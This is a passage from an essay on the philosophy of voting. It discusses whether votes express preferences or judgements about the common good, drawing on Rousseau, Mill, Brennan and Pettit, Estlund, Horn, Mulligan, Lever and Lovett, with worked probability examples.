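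The same reasoning complicates Wolff's example. If the people whom A would serve have on average more than 1.5 times as much at stake as the others, A is the better option by the utilitarian standard, and the majority chose correctly, if only by luck. Such stakes would also help explain why those people vote selfishly, since self-interest seems to affect votes most when it is large and easy to see. If the stakes are equal, weighting by stakes changes nothing, and A is still the wrong winner.

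Some institutions do weight votes. Shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, and Berndt Rasmussen notes that in the European Union's Council of Ministers, as of 2013, the largest states had 29 votes each and Malta had 3. Ordinary elections weight votes more crudely, giving each resident one vote and outsiders none. In 2006 about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm backed a permanent congestion tax. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, many of whose residents drove into the city, held their own votes, and about 60% of voters there opposed it. Across the city and these municipalities combined, about 52.5% of voters were against the tax. Even in the combined count, a daily commuter's vote has the same weight as that of someone who never drives, as if the tax affected them equally.

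People may be more willing to accept weighted votes than one would expect. Berndt Rasmussen describes a 2011 experiment by Girts Dimdins and colleagues, who asked participants to rank voting rules for a decision about a building site. The participants preferred rules that gave more votes to residents with more at stake, measured by changes in the value of their flats or by how close they lived to the site. But the experimenters had told them the stakes, whereas in a general election nobody can measure what each citizen stands to gain from a party's whole programme.

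The evidence on competence is more encouraging. Miller collected 127 multiple-choice tests from about 20 years of classes and scored the most popular answers to each test as if they came from one extra student. The average student scored 62%, the most popular answers 87% and the best student in each class 92%. The popular answers beat the average on every test, even though each new class gave the same wrong answer to a few tricky questions. Miller also used American surveys from 1984 and 1988 to simulate referendums on single issues, and compared them with elections in which people chose the candidate whose position seemed closest to theirs. The election results were close to the referendum results, even though many people were wrong about the candidates' positions.

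Neither test mixes the two kinds of ballot, because the students were all estimating the same answers and the simulated voters were all following their own preferences. Miller warns that the main danger to majorities is unequal information rather than general ignorance. If members of a 40% minority correctly vote for their own interests 80% of the time, and members of the majority do so only 65% of the time, the majority's side can expect 47% of the vote. Even when every voter is selfish, an industry that a regulation would hurt probably knows how it would be affected better than the customers who would benefit do. If some of those customers are also trying to work out what would be best for everyone, the majority will need to understand the facts even better to win.

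## A national election: the dispute over what citizens are being asked

Judges tell jurors which question to answer, and the members of the Bank of England's committee have an inflation target. Voters in a national election get a list of candidates but no instructions on how to choose between them. Some vote for whoever would do most for them, others vote for whoever would do most for the country, and officials count the votes together. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of vote serves the purpose of an election.

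### Votes as opinions about the common good

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens should vote on what would be good for all of them. In *Whether the general will is fallible*, a chapter that SparkNotes reprints, he distinguishes the "general will", which considers only the common interest, from the "will of all", the sum of private wills. He held that voters give their opinions about the general will, and that under the right conditions the majority's opinion is correct. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, quotes Rousseau's conclusion that when the opposite opinion prevails, "this proves merely that I was in error".

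Rousseau did not expect citizens to forget their own interests. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debate how far his theory fits Condorcet's theorem, and Waldron stresses that the general will aims at a good that serves every individual. The passengers on the leaking boat are close to what Rousseau had in mind, because each wants to live and all would be safer rowing.

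When factions form within the state, their members vote on what would be good for the faction, and a citizen who sells a vote says only that the measure would benefit the buyer. Estlund explains that these people are answering a different question from everyone else, so counting their votes with the others does not pool anyone's knowledge.

John Stuart Mill, writing in 1861, compared a vote to "the verdict of a juryman" and thought that citizens hold it in trust for the public. He wanted educated people to have several votes each, because their judgment was likely to be better. Yet he also called it a "personal injustice" to deny somebody a vote altogether. These positions are hard to combine. If votes exist to produce good decisions, a person whose judgment is worthless has no obvious claim to one. (Mill did exclude people who could not read or do arithmetic, who paid no tax or who lived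 on poor relief, but he thought that the state should extend schooling and taxation to everybody.)

Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?* (2024), answers that voting had two purposes for Mill: to inform Parliament about the voter's needs and outlook, and to guide policy towards the common good. On this view, competent people should have more votes because good guidance takes competence, but everybody needs at least one because each person is the best authority on their own life. Telling people that others understand policy better does not insult them, but denying them any vote does, because it implies that their interests are not worth asking about.

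This is attractive because voters usually know their own part of the total value, W(x), better than anybody else, but may know little about the whole. Turner's Mill wants everybody to report their own part and educated people to have more say about the whole.

A voter can hardly use one cross on a ballot paper both to report their interests and to estimate a shared value. Mill relied on Thomas Hare's system of proportional representation, in which almost every voter could expect to have a member of Parliament who shared their outlook and could explain it. When voters choose between two large parties, Parliament learns much less about each voter's life.

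### Two ideals of voting

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit call the two sides of the dispute the *preference ideal* and the *judgement ideal*. Under the preference ideal, people vote for the option they would pick if they could decide the result alone. They may take the public into account, but Brennan and Pettit expect private interests to dominate. Under the judgement ideal, people rank the options only by what is best for everyone and give no extra weight to themselves or their friends.

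Some economists see no real difference, since anyone who votes for a candidate must in some sense prefer that candidate. Brennan and Pettit reply that a judgement about the common good covers only some of the considerations that matter to a voter. A rich voter can sincerely judge that higher taxes would be best for the country and still, all things considered, hope they don't come in.

They also mention a version of the judgement ideal that brings the two closer, in which a voter may conclude that everyone will do best if each person votes for their own interests. This voter reports a private interest for a public-spirited reason. Ann would have done the same if she had scored pizza honestly because she knew that Bill and Cath were scoring for themselves.

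Brennan and Pettit then ask which voting ideal real people could live up to. They imagine a middle-class American in 1988 who would be $12,000 better off under George Bush than under Michael Dukakis. Even if this person had a one in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, a vote for Bush would be worth only a dollar. At a more realistic one in 10 million, it would be worth about a tenth of a cent. If the voter's friends admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them honestly about a vote for Dukakis could easily be worth more. So even selfish people won't reliably vote for the result that suits them.

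The same lack of consequences leaves room for whim, prejudice and the wish to be on the winning side. To counter this, Brennan and Pettit propose making voting less secret. People who have to defend their votes to others can't win much approval by saying that a candidate suits them personally, so the desire for approval would push them towards reasons that everybody can accept. Several voters would enter the polling station together, and each would walk to the booth for their chosen candidate. Officials would keep no record of who voted for whom, but nobody could choose to vote in secret.

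Mill held a similar view by about 1860, when he thought that voters' selfishness had become a greater danger than pressure from landlords and employers. Britain still introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Brennan and Pettit think that bribery would be impractical in large electorates because a party would have to buy too many votes. The risk that an employer or landlord would punish people for their votes is harder to dismiss, and Brennan and Pettit take no firm position on whether to abandon secrecy.

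A further danger is that people will vote as their neighbours do. Brennan and Pettit expect most people in a diverse society to know too many kinds of people for this to happen. Their argument is less convincing for a town where a voter's family, colleagues and friends all support one party. Such conformity matters for accuracy as well as for freedom, because public voting could make an electorate less reliable, as bloc voting did to the panel of doctors, even if each voter thought harder.

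### Votes as statements of what people want

Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, thinks that the judgment reading is wrong about elections. He argues that no policy is correct independently of what citizens want, and that self-government means trying to give them what they ask for. Election officials ask people which candidate they prefer, not which would produce the most total well-being over the next four years. Horn suspects that voters asked the second question would treat it as the first.

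On Horn's account, a vote is correct if the voter follows the rules and the vote reflects what the voter wants that day. A result is correct if the procedure was fair and officials counted accurately. A vote can be correct without being wise, informed or kind, so a man who votes for a party because he wants to see its rivals suffer has voted correctly. The vote doesn't have to serve the voter's own interests either, so Horn's voters report something broader than the friends did when they scored restaurants.

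One of Estlund's two main arguments against this kind of view is that the options on a ballot are choices for a society, not for an individual, so a vote has to answer a question about the society. Horn replies that an individual can choose between options for a society, which seems right. Someone who says "I want a lower speed limit" is talking about the roads that everyone uses, but need not claim that a lower limit would be best for all.

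Estlund also argues that if a fair procedure were all we wanted, we could toss a coin, since it treats everyone equally. He concludes that people who object to the coin must care about getting a better result. Horn answers that they care about getting the result citizens want, which a coin ignores. He then needs to explain why it matters that more people want one option than another. A natural explanation is that satisfying more people is better, but that brings back a standard by which a vote can go wrong. Horn instead treats self-government as valuable in itself, and everyone's choices as equally good starting points. Neither side can prove to the other that its basic value is correct.

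The political theorist Hélène Landemore has asked why campaigners would bother with arguments, or why governments would send citizens a 300-page constitution, if voters were only expressing preferences. Horn can easily explain this, because arguments may persuade people that they would like living under one option more than another. But his explanation implies that people can be wrong about what they would like, which his definition of a correct vote does not allow.

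Suppose the passengers on the leaking boat wrongly believe that the leak is slow, vote to bail, and drown. By Horn's definition every vote is correct and so is the result. Yet they wanted to bail only because they wanted to live. Anyone who thinks that a group should get what its members want has a reason to care whether the chosen option will give it to them. That is a question of fact and doesn't depend on an outsider's idea of what is good for the passengers. Horn accepts that a true democracy may be an unpleasant place to live and says it is odd to expect more from a voting system, but the passengers would probably expect more.

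### Roads, executions and cathedrals

Ronald Dworkin, who raised the objection about double counting, took a middle position. He called an issue *choice-sensitive* if its correct solution depends essentially on what people in the community prefer, and *choice-insensitive* if it does not. As Horn reports, the choice between a new sports centre and a new road is choice-sensitive for Dworkin, so counting residents' preferences is a fairly safe guide. Capital punishment is choice-insensitive, because if executing murderers is unjust, it remains unjust however many people want it. Dworkin thought courts were better suited than voters to decide choice-insensitive issues.

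Dworkin's distinction is about what makes an answer correct, and it does not settle how people should vote. Residents could vote on the sports centre by estimating which project the whole town would enjoy more. They could also vote on whether capital punishment is just by giving their considered opinions, and if they were better than chance, the count would be evidence of the right answer. Anyone who prefers courts for such questions has to think that judges are more reliable than voters, or that people have rights which should not depend on a vote.

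Mulligan goes further than Dworkin and argues that most political disputes, perhaps all of them, presuppose a correct answer. Even the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right may have one, since there is some evidence that driving on the left causes fewer accidents. Mulligan says both sides of the climate change debate agree that governments should act if it is happening, so they are arguing about a fact. People on both sides of the abortion debate believe they are right about the morality of killing a fetus, and would not accept that they merely have different tastes.

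These examples support the claim that people believe there is a correct answer, but they don't prove that there is one. Mulligan's description of the climate debate is also too simple, as he partly concedes, because people who accept the science still disagree about how much the living should give up for future generations. He cites sociotropic voting as evidence of a common goal, but selfish people have reasons to vote that way too.

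Mulligan sees a limit to his own argument in *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic goods with no common measure. In an example from the philosopher Sterling Lamprecht, a commander must choose between using his troops to protect the cathedral at Chartres and saving some of their lives. A utilitarian would compare the happiness that each choice preserves, but a pluralist thinks that both are real goods and that reason cannot settle the choice. If so, there is no right answer for voting to discover. A fair vote may not solve the problem either, because fairness is then one more good to weigh against the others. Mulligan suggests that fairness might be a value of a different order, but leaves the question open.

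A general election can raise all these kinds of issue at once. One party may offer a road that its supporters want, an economic policy that depends on a forecast, and a cut in the arts budget to pay for nurses. A voter has one vote, so has to judge them as a package.

### Does an estimate need a moral fact?

Horn objects that people who read votes as estimates must believe in policies that are best whatever anybody wants. But they need only what Estlund calls a "procedure-independent standard", which is independent of the actual vote that produced a result, not of the voters. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, for example, holds that a decision is legitimate if free and equal citizens would agree to it after reasoning together. That standard depends entirely on what citizens would agree to, but a real vote can still fail to meet it. Total welfare also depends on citizens, and in the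 private road example a majority chose the option with lower total welfare.

Brennan and Pettit similarly argue that the judgement ideal requires only that people can be wrong about some questions of public interest. They allow that there may be no hope of reasoned agreement on matters of ultimate principle.

A majority vote is informative only if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the vote, the voters are judging the same thing, and they are right more often than not. The Bank of England's committee can meet these conditions because its members accept the same inflation target. They can estimate which interest rate would achieve 2% inflation even though no moral fact makes 2% the correct inflation rate.

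The citizens of a whole country agree on fewer standards. Mulligan suggests that a "thin" one is enough, such as "policy should be just", because people who disagree about rights and welfare can still agree on that. The town with two budgets is a good test of this. The utilitarian and the egalitarian can each call their own choice the just one, but unless there is a truth about justice, they are using the same word to judge different things.

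When voters judge by a standard as unspecific as justice, their votes can estimate a single value only if there is a moral fact about what justice requires. A detailed standard, such as total welfare, does not require such a fact, but many people will reject that standard.

Suppose that 60% of voters want the larger total and 40% want the more equal division, and that each voter correctly judges which budget will produce which result 70% of the time. By Miller's formula, the budget with the larger total can expect 54% of the vote, and in a large electorate it almost always wins. If justice requires the larger total, the voters have chosen correctly. If justice requires equality, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the wrong budget. If there is no truth about justice, the result is still the informed majority decision, which depends on facts about the budgets but not on moral facts.

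A standard based on people's interests has its own problems. Estlund points out in the 1989 debate that Arrow's theorem covers every way of combining individual rankings into one, so it is a problem for the idea of a common interest as well as for voting methods. Some sets of interests may have nothing in common. Estlund says one possible reply is that people with such interests do not form a political community, so there is no reason to expect them to have a common good. Using total welfare as the standard avoids the theorem, but only if one person's welfare can be compared with another's.

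### Why not leave it to experts?

Horn warns that anyone who values elections for their accuracy should welcome Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and should give up on democracy if it proved inaccurate. Mulligan partly agrees. He thinks there is a case for a process that leaves out ordinary voters if scientists are more likely than other people to be right about climate change.

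A large electorate can be more reliable than an expert. Someone who is right 85% of the time is about as reliable as a majority of 2,700 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, and national electorates are far larger than that. But this holds only if the voters are better than chance and don't share their mistakes. Waldron points out that Condorcet himself expected a very large assembly to contain so much ignorance and prejudice that its members would do worse than chance on many questions. Condorcet thought such an assembly should choose representatives, or vote only on matters such as security and property, where personal interest helps people to see clearly. Rousseau also had doubts. He called the people a "blind multitude" and thought they needed a wise lawgiver.

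Estlund argues that experts would have no right to rule even if they existed. He thinks political authority must rest on grounds that no reasonable citizen could reject, and citizens reasonably disagree about who the experts on justice are and about any test that would identify them. His alternative, *epistemic proceduralism*, gives authority to a fair procedure if all reasonable citizens can accept that it does better than a random choice and at least as well as any other fair procedure.

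This defence of equal votes relies on accuracy and on a principle about what people may impose on each other. Without that principle, reading votes as estimates favours the better judges. Estlund also admits that he cannot easily rule out a rival he calls "Queen for a Day", in which a lottery picks one voter to make each decision. The lottery is fair, and if most voters are better than chance, it is more accurate than a coin flip. Majority voting is more accurate still if Condorcet's theorem applies to real elections, but Estlund is not confident that it does.

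His argument is strongest on moral questions. People agree more easily on who can forecast the effect of a tax on rents, and governments already delegate some decisions of that kind, such as setting interest rates. Turner's account of Mill gives another reason to consult everybody. An expert who wants to maximise total welfare still has to find out how millions of people live, and those people know more about that than the expert does.

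### What the outvoted should believe

Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about a democrat who is outvoted. She votes for policy A because she thinks the country should adopt it. The majority chooses B, and as a democrat she thinks the country should adopt what the majority chooses. She seems to believe that it should adopt both. Estlund's doctoral thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), argues that the puzzle disappears if votes are statements about the common interest, because the majority's verdict can correct hers. The thesis also recognises the disturbing possibility that members of the minority are simply deferring to the majority.

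Mulligan tries to separate what outvoted people should do from what they should believe. In his example, Sally has studied abortion carefully and concluded that X is the right policy, but she knows that a collective decision is more reliable than she is. Mulligan says she should refuse the power to impose her view, even if she expects the vote to go to Y. Similarly, a parent who doubts vaccines but recognises the scientists' expertise should vaccinate her child, though she need not change her mind.

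Suppose, for example, that Sally gives X a 60% chance of being right. She thinks the voters would certainly choose Y if Y were right, and would choose X 80% of the time if X were right. The probability that the vote will be correct is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, so Sally should let it decide, even though there is a 52% chance that it will go to Y. But if it does go to Y, the probability that Y is right rises to 0.4/0.52, or 77%, and she can't reasonably go on believing in X. Her position makes sense only until she hears the result. After that, if she trusts the voters, she should conclude, as Rousseau says, that she was mistaken.

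In "Beyond Fairness and Deliberation", Estlund denies that an outvoted citizen has to trust the majority, because her confidence that they are wrong is itself a reason to think that they are bad at this question. He also imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and you accept that 999 of the statements are true. You draw one that says that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks that you could accept that the statement is almost certainly correct and still not share the judgment, because the card has not made the act seem permissible to you. This is plausible as a point about understanding but less so about action, since someone who had to decide on a patient's request with no other evidence would be foolish to act against the card.

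Estlund's own solution is that the minority should obey the result without deferring to the majority's judgment. Suppose that voters are right 52% of the time on six questions out of ten and 45% of the time on the other four. They average a little under 50%, yet if there are many of them and they vote independently, the majority is right about six times in ten. People who lose a vote can think this was one of the four questions the majority gets wrong, and still accept the result because the procedure does better than chance and nobody has a better one that all reasonable citizens could accept.

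If votes express wants, losing gives people no reason to reconsider their votes and little reason to obey the result. Horn says that his theory is not meant to prove that governments have authority, and he accepts that a good government may need principles beyond equal votes. Those principles would matter to tenants who lose every vote to a landlord majority.

### What a citizen may do

Most philosophers who write about the ethics of voting assume that citizens must vote for the common good. Lever (2016), in *Must We Vote for the Common Good?*, argues that they sometimes need not. If two candidates seem equally good for the country, a student may choose the one whose policy would mean lower university fees. Lever also thinks that voters may choose a candidate who is good enough for the country instead of the best one. Her example is a voter who chooses an adequate candidate who promises to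 save a beautiful archaeological site in a poor country abroad. The voter accepts that this may not be the best use of public money for fellow citizens. In Lever's view, though, nobody may vote for an interest in dominating or exploiting others.

Jason Brennan compares voters to the chair of the Federal Reserve, who owes the public the best decisions possible. Lever objects that voters exercise a democratic right rather than hold a special office, and that one voter has far less power than an official. She leaves it unclear how much worse for the country a candidate can be and still be acceptable.

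The example of the archaeological site also shows that a nation's common good is not fully agent-neutral. By Nagel's test, "the good of my fellow citizens" refers back to the voter. Citizens of one country all share this aim, but a foreigner has a different one. Someone who votes to protect the site, or to treat foreigners justly even when this is somewhat worse for the country, may therefore have a more agent-neutral aim than someone who votes for the national interest.

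If many people use Lever's permission to break ties by self-interest, they can outvote better-informed voters. Suppose that 80 voters out of 100 can't tell which candidate would be better for the country, so they vote by their own interest in university fees, 48 for A and 32 for B. The other 20 have good evidence about which candidate would be better. B can win only if at least 19 of them vote for B. If the 80 stayed at home, 11 would be enough. Lever finds it odd to recommend abstaining in such cases, but abstaining would leave the decision to the voters with good evidence.

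Lovett, in *Voter Motivation*, asks how voters' motives affect the value that democracy has in itself, apart from its results. He thinks that this value comes from self-rule, which citizens achieve when political events carry out their shared intentions, and from equality, which includes caring about each other's welfare and not wanting to rank above one another. He compares three motives:

- Issue voters support a candidate's policies. If they get them, both the policies and their effects can carry out the voters' intentions.
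- Performance voters want a result, such as prosperity, and choose whoever seems most likely to deliver it. Only the result can carry out their intentions.
- Group voters want to raise the status of people like themselves. They achieve little self-rule, and they damage equality if they are trying to put or keep their group above others.

Lovett sees nothing wrong with black Americans voting for Barack Obama to lift their group out of an inferior position, because voting for that reason is compatible with equality.

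Self-rule also requires competence. Lovett compares incompetent voters to a bad businessman whose rich uncle secretly rescues the firm, so that its success is not really his own. He doubts that American voters are much more competent. According to research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, an extra percentage point of income growth in the six months before a presidential election adds about 7.5 points to the margin of the party in power, while growth earlier in the term makes no difference. Voters also punish that party for droughts and floods.

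Lovett concludes that Americans have little duty to become well-informed issue voters, because one person's effort cannot produce self-rule when so many others do not make it. Their remaining duty is not to vote to preserve or create a group's superiority, and he counts voting out of party loyalty as doing so. Whether he is right about this depends on the kind of loyalty. He cites evidence that partisans talk about their party as "we" and take attacks on it personally. But a voter who has no time to study the candidates may pick a party because its governments have usually been good for the country. That voter relies on a rough estimate of the common good and need not want to rank above anybody.
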